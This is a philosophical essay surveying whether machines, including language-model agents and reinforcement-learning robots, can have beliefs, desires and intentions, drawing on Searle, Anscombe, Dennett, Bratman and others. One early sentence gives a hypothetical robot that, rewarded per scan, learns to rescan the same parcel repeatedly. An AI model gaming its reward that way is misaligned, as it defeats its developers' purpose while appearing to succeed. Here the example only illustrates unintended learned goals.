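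Training an AI system differs from evolution, which has no aims, because developers choose what to reward. It also differs from upbringing, because a child already has wants before her parents begin to shape them, and an untrained network perhaps has none. But these differences don't obviously make the system's goals borrowed from its developers. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to suit their own purposes, yet when a sheepdog rounds up the neighbour's ducks, the urge is the dog's own. Trained machines can also surprise their makers. A robot rewarded for every parcel it scans at a doorstep might learn to scan the same parcel over and over. That goal wouldn't be borrowed, because nobody wanted the robot to do this.

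Searle could answer that the robot has no goal and only behaves as if it had one, however useful it may be to take the intentional stance towards it. But then the origin of the goal no longer matters, because a robot that came together by chance in a scrapyard would also only behave as if it had a goal. Searle needs a reason to think that the dog has real mental states and the robot does not.

### The connection principle

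Searle (1990) argues in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* that any unconscious state with genuine intentionality (aboutness) must be accessible in principle to consciousness. He calls this the "connection principle".

This is the most direct answer to the parity argument. The driver who takes her exit in mid-conversation may not be conscious of her intention to go home, but she would become conscious of it if her passenger asked where they were going. Nothing like this can happen in a machine that is never conscious. Searle can therefore agree that human acts are often intentional despite having unconscious causes, and even that a lack of conscious causes does not by itself disqualify the robot. On his view, the robot is disqualified because none of its states could ever be conscious, so it has no mental states.

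Searle's argument starts from what he calls aspectual shape. People always think of things under some aspect. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, but he did not want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. Searle claims that no description of behaviour or neurons can fully capture this. But while a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists except neurons and what they are doing. If the state still has an aspectual shape, the only source he sees for it is the conscious thought that the state could become.

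Kirk Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, accepts the principle but not this argument for it. Searle needs the claim that the neurons are not sufficient for aspectual shape while the state is unconscious. If this means that a description of the neurons does not logically imply what the person is thinking, it may be true. But the neurons could still produce the aspectual shape, as Searle believes they do in conscious thought, without any need to bring in consciousness. If it means that the neurons cannot produce the shape, then either neurons never can, which contradicts Searle's view that brain processes cause all mental states, or they can do so only for conscious states, which is what he was trying to prove.

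Cognitive scientists raise a different objection, because they explain speech by rules of grammar that speakers follow but cannot bring to mind. If those explanations are right, some mental states can never become conscious, and the principle is false. Searle replies that speakers follow no such rules. In his view, the brain produces the patterns in speech mechanically, and they are useful to the organism, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

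It is also unclear what "in principle" rules out. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, quote Searle allowing that an unconscious state may be "impossible to bring to consciousness for various reasons" and still count as mental. They imagine a pill that makes the rules of grammar accessible to introspection. If such a pill is possible, the rules might pass Searle's test. They also complain that his only argument is that he cannot think of anything else that would distinguish real intentionality (aboutness) from the fake kind, which they say gives no reason to favor access to consciousness over any arbitrary factor.

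But the objection from cognitive science gives only limited support to the view that machines can have intentions. Fodor and Lepore point out that every unconscious state that cognitive scientists posit belongs, as far as anyone knows, to a creature that is conscious at least some of the time. Cognitive scientists don't need to posit "intentional zombies", creatures that have beliefs and desires but are never conscious. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that such creatures are impossible, though they think nobody has explained why. A defender of machine intentions therefore has to show that a system can have mental states without ever being conscious, not just that some human mental states can never become conscious. Millikan's theory, if correct, would allow such a system.

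The principle also makes it hard to explain how unconscious intentions cause human actions. According to *Searle's unconscious mind (2000)*, Searle in effect concedes that unconscious states lack the aspectual shape they would need to explain behaviour. Prata (2022), in *A Teoria Disposicional de Searle e o Problema da Causação Mental Inconsciente*, also argues that Searle's reasoning is incompatible with unconscious mental causation. Under the principle, while the driver is talking, her intention to go home consists only of neurons that could later produce a conscious thought. The neurons cause her to turn the wheel, and the later thought, which may never occur, plays no part. If the neurons are enough to make her act intentional, it is not clear why a machine's circuits could not make its acts intentional too. If they are not enough, she did not take the exit intentionally either, and the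 principle no longer distinguishes her from the robot.

Searle argues for the principle, but he assumes the disputed point at the most important step. This leaves only the intuition that anything with a mind must be conscious at some time. Some of his critics share that intuition, which is a reason to take it seriously but does not prove it.

### Himma on accountability

Kenneth Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, writes that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to tell right from wrong. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that both abilities require consciousness. He also argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame, so it would make no sense to hold an unconscious computer to account, however sophisticated it was.

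This is plausible about blame but, as with Mr Y, it leaves open whether the computer does things on purpose. Himma himself separates agency from moral agency. He says that dogs perform acts, even though they cannot deliberate about reasons, while trees merely grow leaves. A machine might be like the dog, acting without being accountable. Some philosophers would grant machines more than this. According to MINT's summary of *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, Jen Semler argues that a being could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, all without being conscious.

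### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) suggests a further argument, although she was not writing about machines. She held that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without observing it, and can usually say why. A woman pumping water into a cistern does not need to watch her arms to know that she is pumping. If a machine can learn what it is doing only by monitoring itself, or cannot know it at all, it does nothing intentionally on Anscombe's view.

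*Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* warns that readers have made too much of the phrase "without observation" and too little of what Anscombe meant by practical knowledge. She illustrates practical knowledge with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it, whereas if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopping list, because her actions are supposed to match it.

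Some machines produce reports of this kind. Suppose the delivery robot transmits "turning left into Mill Lane", a message generated from the same plan that controls its wheels. If it then slips on ice and slides straight ahead, the mistake is in the movement, and the robot corrects its wheels, not its plan. It could also report a reason for the turn, since the plan includes it as a step towards the customer's door. A robot that worked out what it was doing from its wheel sensors might report more accurately, but it would be like the detective.

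It is harder to say whether the first robot's report is knowledge. When the robot slid, it was not turning left, so it did not know that it was. But people can also fail to do what they think they are doing. Anne Newstead asks how agents can know what they are doing without looking, when success depends partly on the world, and any good answer for people might also cover the robot. It is also unclear whether the robot understands its own message, which again raises the question of whether its states are really about anything.

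A chatbot's explanations of its own behaviour may be more like the detective's notes. If it produces them afterwards from a record of what it did, it is interpreting its behaviour much as an onlooker would. Researchers can, however, test how well such self-reports match what happens inside the model. Jan Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, grants that we may attribute knowledge to chatbots based on large language models, because their answers are often correct, but argues that they do not use this knowledge as a basis for what they do in conversation. He argues that more data and training will not change this, because the fault lies in the core training technique. If he is right, such a chatbot would fail Anscombe's test even when it described its behaviour correctly.

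Anscombe's test may be too strict even for people. Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and does not know whether the tenth is coming out. If it comes out, he has made it intentionally. Anscombe's defenders could say that he knows he is trying to make ten copies, but they would then require less knowledge than she did. The survey answers about Suzy and her front door also suggest that the test is too strict, though they are weaker evidence.

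A sceptic also cannot simply add Anscombe's argument to Baker's, because Baker thinks that "I" refers to the person who uses it, while Anscombe denied that it refers to anything. *What am I and What am I doing?* argues that this denial is essential to her account of action. If so, anyone who accepts her account has to give up Baker's explanation of first-person thought.

### Every possible machine, or only some

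Baker meant her argument to apply to every machine that runs on a program. But if dogs can act on purpose with only a rudimentary perspective, her argument excludes machines from the kind of agency that persons have, but perhaps not from acting intentionally.

The argument from borrowed goals and meanings is strongest against systems like the search engine, whose makers specified its task and whose output matters only to the people who read it. The argument is weaker against a robot that corrects its own map and has learned goals nobody gave it. Anscombe's test depends even more on design, since an engineer could change the result by connecting the robot's reports to the plan that controls its wheels.

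The connection principle applies most widely, because no improvement in planning, learning or self-monitoring would satisfy it unless it also made the machine conscious. But the principle would exclude every possible machine only if no machine could be conscious, which Searle did not believe. He regarded the brain as a machine and thought that an artefact with the same causal powers could think. On his view, the delivery robot might have intentions if it were built from the right sort of material, but a better program would not give it any.

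## The view that machines can have beliefs, desires and intentions

Many philosophers define belief and desire without mentioning consciousness or living tissue, and by their definitions a machine could believe and desire things. Interpretationists look at how well attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts what it does, while functionalists look at what its internal states cause. Either approach might show that the delivery robot wants to reach a customer's door, but it would take a further argument to show that the robot also intends to get there.

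### Prediction as the test

*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) quotes Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance. The observer works out what a rational agent with the thing's situation and purpose ought to believe and want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. If the delivery robot has a parcel for Mill Lane and its camera detects a barrier across the usual street, a neighbour who knows nothing about its software can predict that it will go round by the canal.

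Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the physical stance, where we predict from the laws of physics, and the design stance, where we predict from what a thing is for. The design stance is enough to predict what an alarm clock will do. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we can use the intentional stance to predict its behaviour reliably and in rich detail.

It is less clear whether Dennett thought that such a system really has beliefs and desires. Datteri reads him as an instrumentalist, for whom they are useful fictions. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote him as saying that any system the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The difference matters because, if a robot's beliefs and desires are useful fictions, we learn from them only how to talk about the robot. List (2025), in *Can AI systems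 have free will?*, takes the success of the stance as evidence of agency and not as its definition, much as physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much.

A common objection is that the test is too easy to pass. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is 17, and this prediction hardly ever fails. Dennett replies that the intentional stance has to explain the system better than the other two stances do. Anyone who knows what thermostats are for can already predict what one will do, so talk of its beliefs adds nothing. Datteri, drawing on the psychologist John Anderson, points out that a thermostat can have a goal without desiring anything.

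But an engineer who wrote the robot's route planner could perhaps predict every turn from its design, and it would be odd if the robot had beliefs for the neighbour but not for her. Dennett discussed an extreme version of this problem, in which Martians can predict everything a stockbroker does from physics alone. When he phones in an order for shares, they foresee each movement of his fingers, but they miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett thought that this pattern was real whether or not the Martians noticed it. The robot's behaviour has a similar but much simpler pattern, since it finds another way to the same door whichever street the council closes. On this view the thermostat, the robot and the stockbroker differ in degree, with no sharp line where belief begins.

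Using the word "belief" this broadly makes it less informative. A reader commenting on the 2024 online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that nobody who says a thermostat "wants" something expects it to make long-term plans. People adjust their expectations to the thing they are talking about. We therefore learn little from being told that a machine has beliefs and desires in this sense, until someone says which ones it has and how they work together.

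### The causal role

Functionalists define a belief or desire by what causes it and what it causes. Perception and evidence produce beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action. On this view, any state that plays the role of a belief is a belief, just as a cork, a screw cap and a glass stopper can all close a bottle. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses the name "cognition thesis" for the related idea that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures. Scientists already apply cognitive terms to bees and octopuses, and some apply them to slime moulds, which have no neurons.

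Functionalists care about what happens inside a system, which interpretationists can mostly ignore. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. Someone taking the intentional stance might predict its replies very well, but nothing inside the machine would function as a belief.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language-model agents have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language-model agent combines such a model with a memory and a way to act. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations in English,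 and the language model scores them for importance and draws general conclusions from them. The model also writes a plan for each day, which it can revise during the day.

One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like, and it worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare agents like this one with each theory:

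| Theory | What a belief or desire requires | What in the agent might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism (Stalnaker, Marcus) | a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | the dispositions that its stored sentences produce, such as inviting residents |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Dennett) | behaviour that makes sense as rational, given the belief or desire | a day of conversations that have little in common apart from the party |
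| Representationalism (Fodor) | a state that has meaning, causes behaviour and mostly fits the generalisations of folk psychology | the English sentences in its memory |
| Functionalism (Putnam, Lewis) | a state with the right relations to inputs, behaviour and other states | the same sentences, which its programmers designed to work as folk psychology would lead one to expect |
| Psychofunctionalism | a state with the role that science finds in human cognition | possibly nothing, because its internal workings are so unlike a human being's |
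| Wide dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | dispositions to act, to think and to have certain experiences | the first two, which would make it a borderline believer if it is not conscious |
| Hedonic theory of desire | a disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so | nothing, unless it is conscious |

The number of favourable theories alone is not much evidence, because they overlap: narrow dispositionalism, for instance, is a form of functionalism. The argument from representationalism also has a gap. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it clear that the English sentences in the memory have meaning, but Searle would call that meaning derived, which reopens the dispute about the robot's map.

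A bigger difficulty is that the memory contains only a fraction of what the agent would have to believe. To plan the party, it has to take into account that guests need to know the date, which isn't recorded in its memory. This information comes from the language model, so it matters whether the model itself has beliefs.

A language model's training rewarded only the accurate prediction of text, so a sceptic may say that it has no beliefs. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List quotes, reply that beliefs might be very helpful for predicting text. People do better at playing a board game, investing money or planning a trip from Prague to Toronto if they have true beliefs, even though acquiring them is not the goal. A model that has to continue a traveller's account of that trip might similarly do better with something like a map. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models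 have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter", to which studies of their internal workings are relevant.

This removes an objection, but it does not show that models have beliefs. A model also has to predict text by people who are wrong. If the writer of a pamphlet claims that the earth is flat, the next sentence is probably false too, and a good model will predict a false sentence. The model may therefore represent what many writers believe without believing any of it. Functionalists hold that a representation can be a system's belief only if it guides what the system itself does.

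### Answers that change with the prompt

Chatbots sometimes answer differently when a user rewords a question, and a system that gives two people opposite answers doesn't seem to believe either answer. Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply in *Going Whole Hog* that it is a fallacy to infer from a system's poor performance that it has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans. This is true, but it doesn't fully help an interpretationist, because if a system's answers varied enough, we could no longer predict them by ascribing beliefs to it.

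Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well a single belief predicts a model's answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about what to do. They inferred one number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. These predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, where guessing would get 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

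Some of the questions presented the same choice in different words. In one version, a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. In another, a winning bet gains two points and a losing bet loses one. If only the expected result matters, one should act in both cases whenever the probability is above a third. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was worded as a bet, but such differences were largely gone in the strongest model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, likewise reports that larger models more often pass checks on whether their stated beliefs are consistent.

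The objection is therefore much weaker for the best models, at least on one-off decisions like these. But a spreadsheet that calculated a probability and compared it with a threshold would be even more consistent, and few people think spreadsheets have beliefs. The experiment also provides little evidence about desires, because most of the decision prompts specified the goal. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, and further experiments may not resolve those disagreements.

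### From wanting to intending

Even a machine with beliefs and desires might have no intentions. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions are not just strong desires. People make up their minds in advance because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. On his account, an intention settles what to do, and the agent stops weighing the options unless something important changes. An intention also rules out incompatible options and prompts the agent to work out how to carry it out. Someone who intends to fly to Rome in June won't agree to teach a course in London that month, and she will have to think about tickets.

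Suppose a theatre uses a language-model agent to get a piano from a warehouse to its stage by Friday. The agent can send messages, make bookings and write to a file that it reads before each step. The week might go like this:

1. On Monday the agent compares prices and writes, "Hire a van for Thursday morning."
2. On Tuesday a piano tuner asks to visit the warehouse on Thursday morning. The agent reads its file, offers her Friday at the theatre instead, and writes that down.
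3. It then works out that nobody is going to load the piano, and writes, "Book two movers for Thursday at 9."
4. On Wednesday the hire company cancels. The agent finds another van that is free only in the afternoon, corrects the first entry and asks the movers to come at 2.

The entry about the van seems to do everything Bratman requires of an intention. After writing it, the agent does not compare days again until the cancellation gives it a reason to. Because of the entry, the agent looks for movers and turns down the tuner's proposal, which it would otherwise have had no reason to refuse. On Wednesday it changes only the part of the plan that has failed.

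However, whether a sentence in a file records an intention depends on how the agent uses it, not just on how it reads. A person can have "Go running" on a to-do list without intending to run. Similarly, if the agent reconsiders which day to book every time it reads the file, and keeps Thursday only because it reaches the same conclusion again, the entry has not settled the choice. A developer could test for this by making Wednesday slightly cheaper after the agent has chosen Thursday. An agent that had settled on Thursday would normally keep the booking, while one that was deciding afresh at every step would switch.

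Some philosophers would object that the entry cannot be an intention because it has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) show in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* how a model's text, even when new, might inherit its meaning from the human writing the model learned from. They think this explanation is harder to apply when a model invents a name for something new, since the name has no earlier use from which to inherit meaning. One solution would be to grant that the model has intentions. The word "Thursday" in the theatre's file still causes the van to come on Thursday, whatever the word means there.

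### Playing a character

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. It has learned from the writing of many people, and its developers have set it up to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant would. If it says that it wants to survive, it is producing what such a character might say, and it need not want anything. They give the example of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have chosen one. It can make up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object.

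In Bratman's terms, this chatbot has settled nothing, which is a good reason not to rely on what a chatbot says it intends. But this is easy to fix. If the chatbot writes "violin" in a hidden file at the start and consults it before each answer, it has settled on the violin. Written reasoning can have a similar effect. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning tended to be alike, and about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

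Playing a role also doesn't rule out having intentions. An actor who plays a burglar does not intend to steal anything, but the theatre's agent really has hired a van. If the agent is playing an efficient assistant, it does so by doing what an efficient assistant does, much as Mr Y really carried the suitcase. The comparison with acting is also awkward for a sceptic, because actors play their parts on purpose. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something and believing that the other person may know it. If a model has a reason of this kind for playing its character, it has at least one want of its own, and otherwise "playing" is the wrong word for what it does.

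It is harder to say what has the intention. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates, including the model, a single run of the model with its own text, and the character it adopts. None of these quite fits the theatre's agent, because its plan is in a file. A different model could take over on Thursday morning, read the file and get the piano delivered. The best candidate may be the whole system, including the file.

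### What the observer contributes

Cappelen and Dever defend a much stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT has a mind much like a human one. They infer its mental states from simple observations, such as that it answered a question. Answering is an action, and they consider actions strong evidence of intentions. They treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what constitutes one, so they deny that their argument is functionalist. Similarly, someone who sees Jones holding a knife over a corpse reasonably concludes that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. They argue that thought experiments like Searle's show only what everyone already knew, that evidence of a mind can be misleading.

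Cappelen and Dever trust such observations because, they argue, people are very good at telling what has a mind. Hardly anyone thinks a pavement has beliefs, while hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT think it understands their questions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that such judgements may come from the observer's habits of interpretation. People credited even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, with understanding. Cappelen and Dever respond that the impression soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with current models. Freire and colleagues point out that these models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also attributes people's judgements about chatbots partly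 to anthropomorphic assumptions, though it agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy of language contains such assumptions too.

The critics have the stronger argument. People's good record of detecting minds comes from a world in which almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that people detect only something that usually accompanies a mind. If that something is fluent conversation, the record is no evidence about a machine that might converse without a mind. The comparison with Jones fails for a similar reason. The knife is strong evidence of guilt because innocent people are seldom found holding one over a corpse. But a system that has learned from human writing would probably say "I want to help" whether or not it wanted anything.

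But this criticism applies more to what a machine says than to what it does over several days. The theatre's agent has to coordinate the van, the movers and the tuner to get the piano onto the stage, and an observer's habits of interpretation don't affect whether it succeeds. A developer can also check what the entry in the file does without relying on anyone's impression of the agent.

### Why the unconscious premise is hardly needed

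The parity argument is largely unnecessary for most interpretationists and functionalists. They already accept its conclusion, because they don't make consciousness a condition for having beliefs, desires or intentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an advanced alien species and suggest that people could know that its members had beliefs and desires while still doubting that they were conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says that Cappelen and Dever's position is also neutral on consciousness. Even if psychologists found that a conscious decision precedes everything people do on purpose, these philosophers could still say that the theatre's agent intended to hire the van.

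People who think belief or desire involves experience would disagree. The unconscious causes of human action would not change their minds, because a person who acts without conscious thought is still disposed to have experiences, and perhaps the machine is not. The everyday concept of intentional action may still require the machine to be aware of its act, but perhaps it could be aware in the relevant sense without having experiences.

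In one respect, the theatre's agent is an easier case than the driver who takes her exit during a conversation. Anyone can read the agent's commitments in its file, but philosophers disagree about whether the driver had any intention to take the exit at that moment.

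## The view that automatic behaviour can be intentional in people and machines alike

Functionalists can defend machine intentions without asking how much human behaviour is habitual. Some other philosophers and computer scientists start from habit, so they need the parity argument. Whether that argument works depends on what makes the driver's act intentional when she takes her exit without thinking about it.

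### Davidson on acting without deliberation

Davidson's account, on which Berkich relied against Baker, is that a person acts intentionally when she acts for a reason, meaning that her desire and belief cause the act. Davidson insisted on causation because people often have reasons that they don't act on. A man may take the stairs when he wants exercise and also wants to avoid a colleague in the lift. If his wish to avoid the colleague was the only cause, he did not take the stairs for the exercise.

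Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, quotes Davidson as denying that an agent "goes through a process of deliberation or reasoning" whenever he acts intentionally. Davidson's example is a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste, perhaps while thinking about something else. The cook acts intentionally as long as he has attitudes and beliefs from which he could have concluded that adding spice was desirable, had he been aware of them and had the time. A driver who automatically takes her exit also meets this condition, since she wants to get home and believes that the exit leads there.

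But a belief and a desire can cause the right act in the wrong way, through a deviant causal chain. When a hijacker diverted Smith's plane to the London he had wanted all along, the luck came after Smith had acted. In Davidson's best-known case, the luck comes earlier. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire cause the very movement he believed would rid him of the weight, yet he does not let go on purpose. Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is. Many later philosophers have answered that the mental state must guide the movement as well as start it, and the climber's horror does not guide his hands.

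Machines can have deviant causal chains too. Suppose a delivery robot's software rates a left turn so highly that the calculation overheats a chip, which jams the steering to the left. The robot goes the way its software had rated highly, but the software did not steer it there. Anyone who calls a robot's turn intentional therefore has to show that some internal state guided the turn, not just that the two matched.

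In a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), Sofia Bonicalzi argues that even in people, an action comes from several interacting systems and not from a single, self-contained intention. If she is right, looking for one state that commits the robot to turning means holding it to a standard that human brains don't meet either.

### Schlosser on habits

Davidson's requirement is loose, since it depends only on what the cook could have worked out. According to Schlosser, most philosophers now require an intention that initiates and guides the act, but the intention need only be consciously accessible, meaning that the agent could say what it was if asked. This lets them treat habits as intentional. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic processes (System 1) from slow, effortful ones (System 2), and one estimate puts the share of behaviour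 under conscious control at about 5%. If only that share counted as intentional, people would do very little on purpose.

Schlosser thinks accessibility is not enough. He considers someone who has absorbed a social stereotype from her surroundings, so that meeting a member of the group activates a goal in her, such as being rude. She is unaware of the goal, but it adapts her behaviour to the situation, as an intention would. He is inclined to say she is not being rude on purpose, and he describes such behaviour as "goal-directed, but not intentional". She lacks a suitable history, whereas the cook has spiced many stews before, at least sometimes with conscious intent.

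On Schlosser's definition, an act can be intentional in two ways. The first is that a conscious intention initiates and guides it. The second is that it comes from a habit the agent formed by doing such things with conscious intent, or picked up in another way, such as by imitation, and later endorsed by consciously forming the intention. The intention behind the habit must still be accessible to her, and she must still be willing to endorse it. Schlosser calls such habitual acts derivatively intentional because they owe their status to earlier conscious acts.

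One of his own examples is a driver who turns right at the same junction every morning, sometimes without noticing it. The woman who takes her exit in mid-conversation is in the same position. She chose the route consciously when it was new to her, she could say where she is going, and she still wants to go there. But suppose she moved house last month and takes the old exit by mistake. The habit has the same history, but she would no longer endorse the intention behind it. On this definition, then, she did not take the exit intentionally, which seems right and is probably what she would say herself.

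The case for requiring a conscious history is weaker. The rude person has no such history, but she also could not report her goal, so either fact might explain why her rudeness seems unintentional. A better test would be someone who has an accessible intention that she never consciously formed. Suppose a new employee picks up her colleagues' habit of speaking quietly outside the meeting room, without ever thinking about it. When a visitor asks why she does it, she answers at once that she doesn't want to disturb the people inside. If her answer is true, it was presumably true last week as well. Yet on Schlosser's definition, she was not lowering her voice on purpose last week but could be tomorrow, because she has now endorsed the habit.

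### Slors on plans that wait for a trigger

People can also act with little thought when they are not following a habit. Suppose the driver consciously decides at lunch to buy milk on the way home, at a petrol station where she has never stopped. At six o'clock, still deep in conversation, she sees the sign and pulls in almost without noticing.

The Dutch philosopher Marc Slors explains such cases by saying that a person who decides to carry out a plan in effect loads a program into her brain, where it waits until some unconscious event sets it off, as summarised by Bergstra (2013) in *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing*. Slors later described this using Fred Dretske's distinction between structuring and triggering causes. An electrician who wires a lamp is the structuring cause of its lighting up, and a finger on the switch is the triggering cause. Likewise, the decision at lunch was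 the structuring cause of the action, and the sign triggered it. Experiments that find unconscious brain activity just before a movement may reveal the triggering cause without showing that the structuring cause was unconscious too.

Slors can say the same about the exit. When the driver set off for home, she made herself ready to respond to the sign, and she did not need to think of home again when she saw it. His account also covers the milk. Schlosser's definition, taken literally, seems to leave it out, because she has no habit of stopping there and, at six o'clock, no conscious intention to stop.

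Bergstra adds that the stored code should stay in place until something triggers it or the person makes another decision, and that it should work even if she has forgotten the original decision. The delivery robot almost fits this description, since it computes its route at the depot and makes each turn when its camera recognises the corner. But Slors is defending the influence of conscious decisions, and nobody supposes that the robot's route calculation was conscious.

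### Ashton and Franklin on model-free agents

In 2025 Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argued that even a machine that makes no plans can have intent. They were writing about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. A model-based agent predicts what each action will lead to before it chooses. A model-free agent instead stores a value for each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest value, without predicting what will follow. Ashton and Franklin compare model-free choice to fast, automatic human thought and argue that intention can be present in both.

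They rely partly on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who defines intending a result as acting because one wants it and believes that the act may bring it about. Duff also offers a test of failure, by which a result is intended if the act would have failed without it. Suppose a man throws a pebble at a friend's window to wake him, and the glass breaks. The throw would have failed if the friend had slept on, but not if the glass had survived, so the man intended to wake his friend but not to break the window.

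Their other definition is the causal one from *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, by Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German, which is based on how far an outcome depended on what the agent wanted. None of these definitions mentions consciousness, and a model-free agent has something that might fit each of them. Its rewards could stand in for desires and its stored values for beliefs. When an action brings less reward than its stored value, the agent computes an error and lowers the value, which looks like a simple way of registering failure. The agent would also have learned to act differently if its developers had rewarded something else.

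Ashton and Franklin concede, however, that such an agent cannot foresee what its acts will lead to or explain why it performs them. A value of 10 for turning left contains no information about whether the points come from a parcel, a charging station or a smooth road. Similarly, a person can remember that a restaurant is good after forgetting everything about the food. The agent may in some sense believe that turning left is worthwhile, but it has no belief that turning left will get a parcel delivered, the kind of belief Duff's definition requires.

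The test of failure is supposed to identify which result the agent was trying to achieve, but the error signal is a single number and cannot do that. If the robot loses a point for every minute on the road, a slow traffic light produces an error just as a missing customer does, even though the robot was not trying to make the light turn green. At most, the model-free agent intends to turn left, and it is much harder to argue that it intends to deliver anything.

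### What happens when the reward disappears

A small example shows how the two kinds of agent differ. At one corner the delivery robot can turn left to a parcel locker in Mill Lane or right to a locker by the canal. A delivery in Mill Lane earns 10 points and one by the canal earns 6. After each trip, a model-free robot updates the value of the turning it took:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (points earned − old value)

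Both values start at 0. The first three left turns raise the value of turning left to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88. If the robot tries both turnings often enough, the values settle close to 10 for left and 6 for right, and from then on it turns left. The Mill Lane locker then closes, and deliveries there earn nothing.

| Trip after the closure | Value of left | Value of right | Turning taken | Points earned | New value of left |
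|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | left | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | left | 0 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | left | 0 | 5.12 |
| 4 | 5.12 | 6 | right | 6 | 5.12 |

The robot makes three useless trips before it changes course. With a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2, it would make ten. A message from the depot on the morning of the closure would not help, because the robot stores nothing about lockers that the message could correct, and only further trips can change its values.

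A model-based robot stores where each turn leads (left to Mill Lane, right to the canal) separately from what deliveries there earn (10 and 6 points). When the message arrives, the robot changes the 10 to 0. At the corner it calculates that turning left will now earn 0 and turning right 6, so it turns right on the first trip. Without the message, it too would probably go to Mill Lane at least once. Its advantage is that it can use what it learns about an outcome without having to repeat the action.

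Psychologists use the same idea to test whether an animal's behaviour is habitual. In experiments from the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, those with moderate training pressed it less. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, apparently no longer for the sake of the food.

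The effect of long training has been harder to show in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it. The test isn't conclusive even for rats, since a rat that plans might also keep pressing the lever if it thought the food was bad only in the place where it fell ill.

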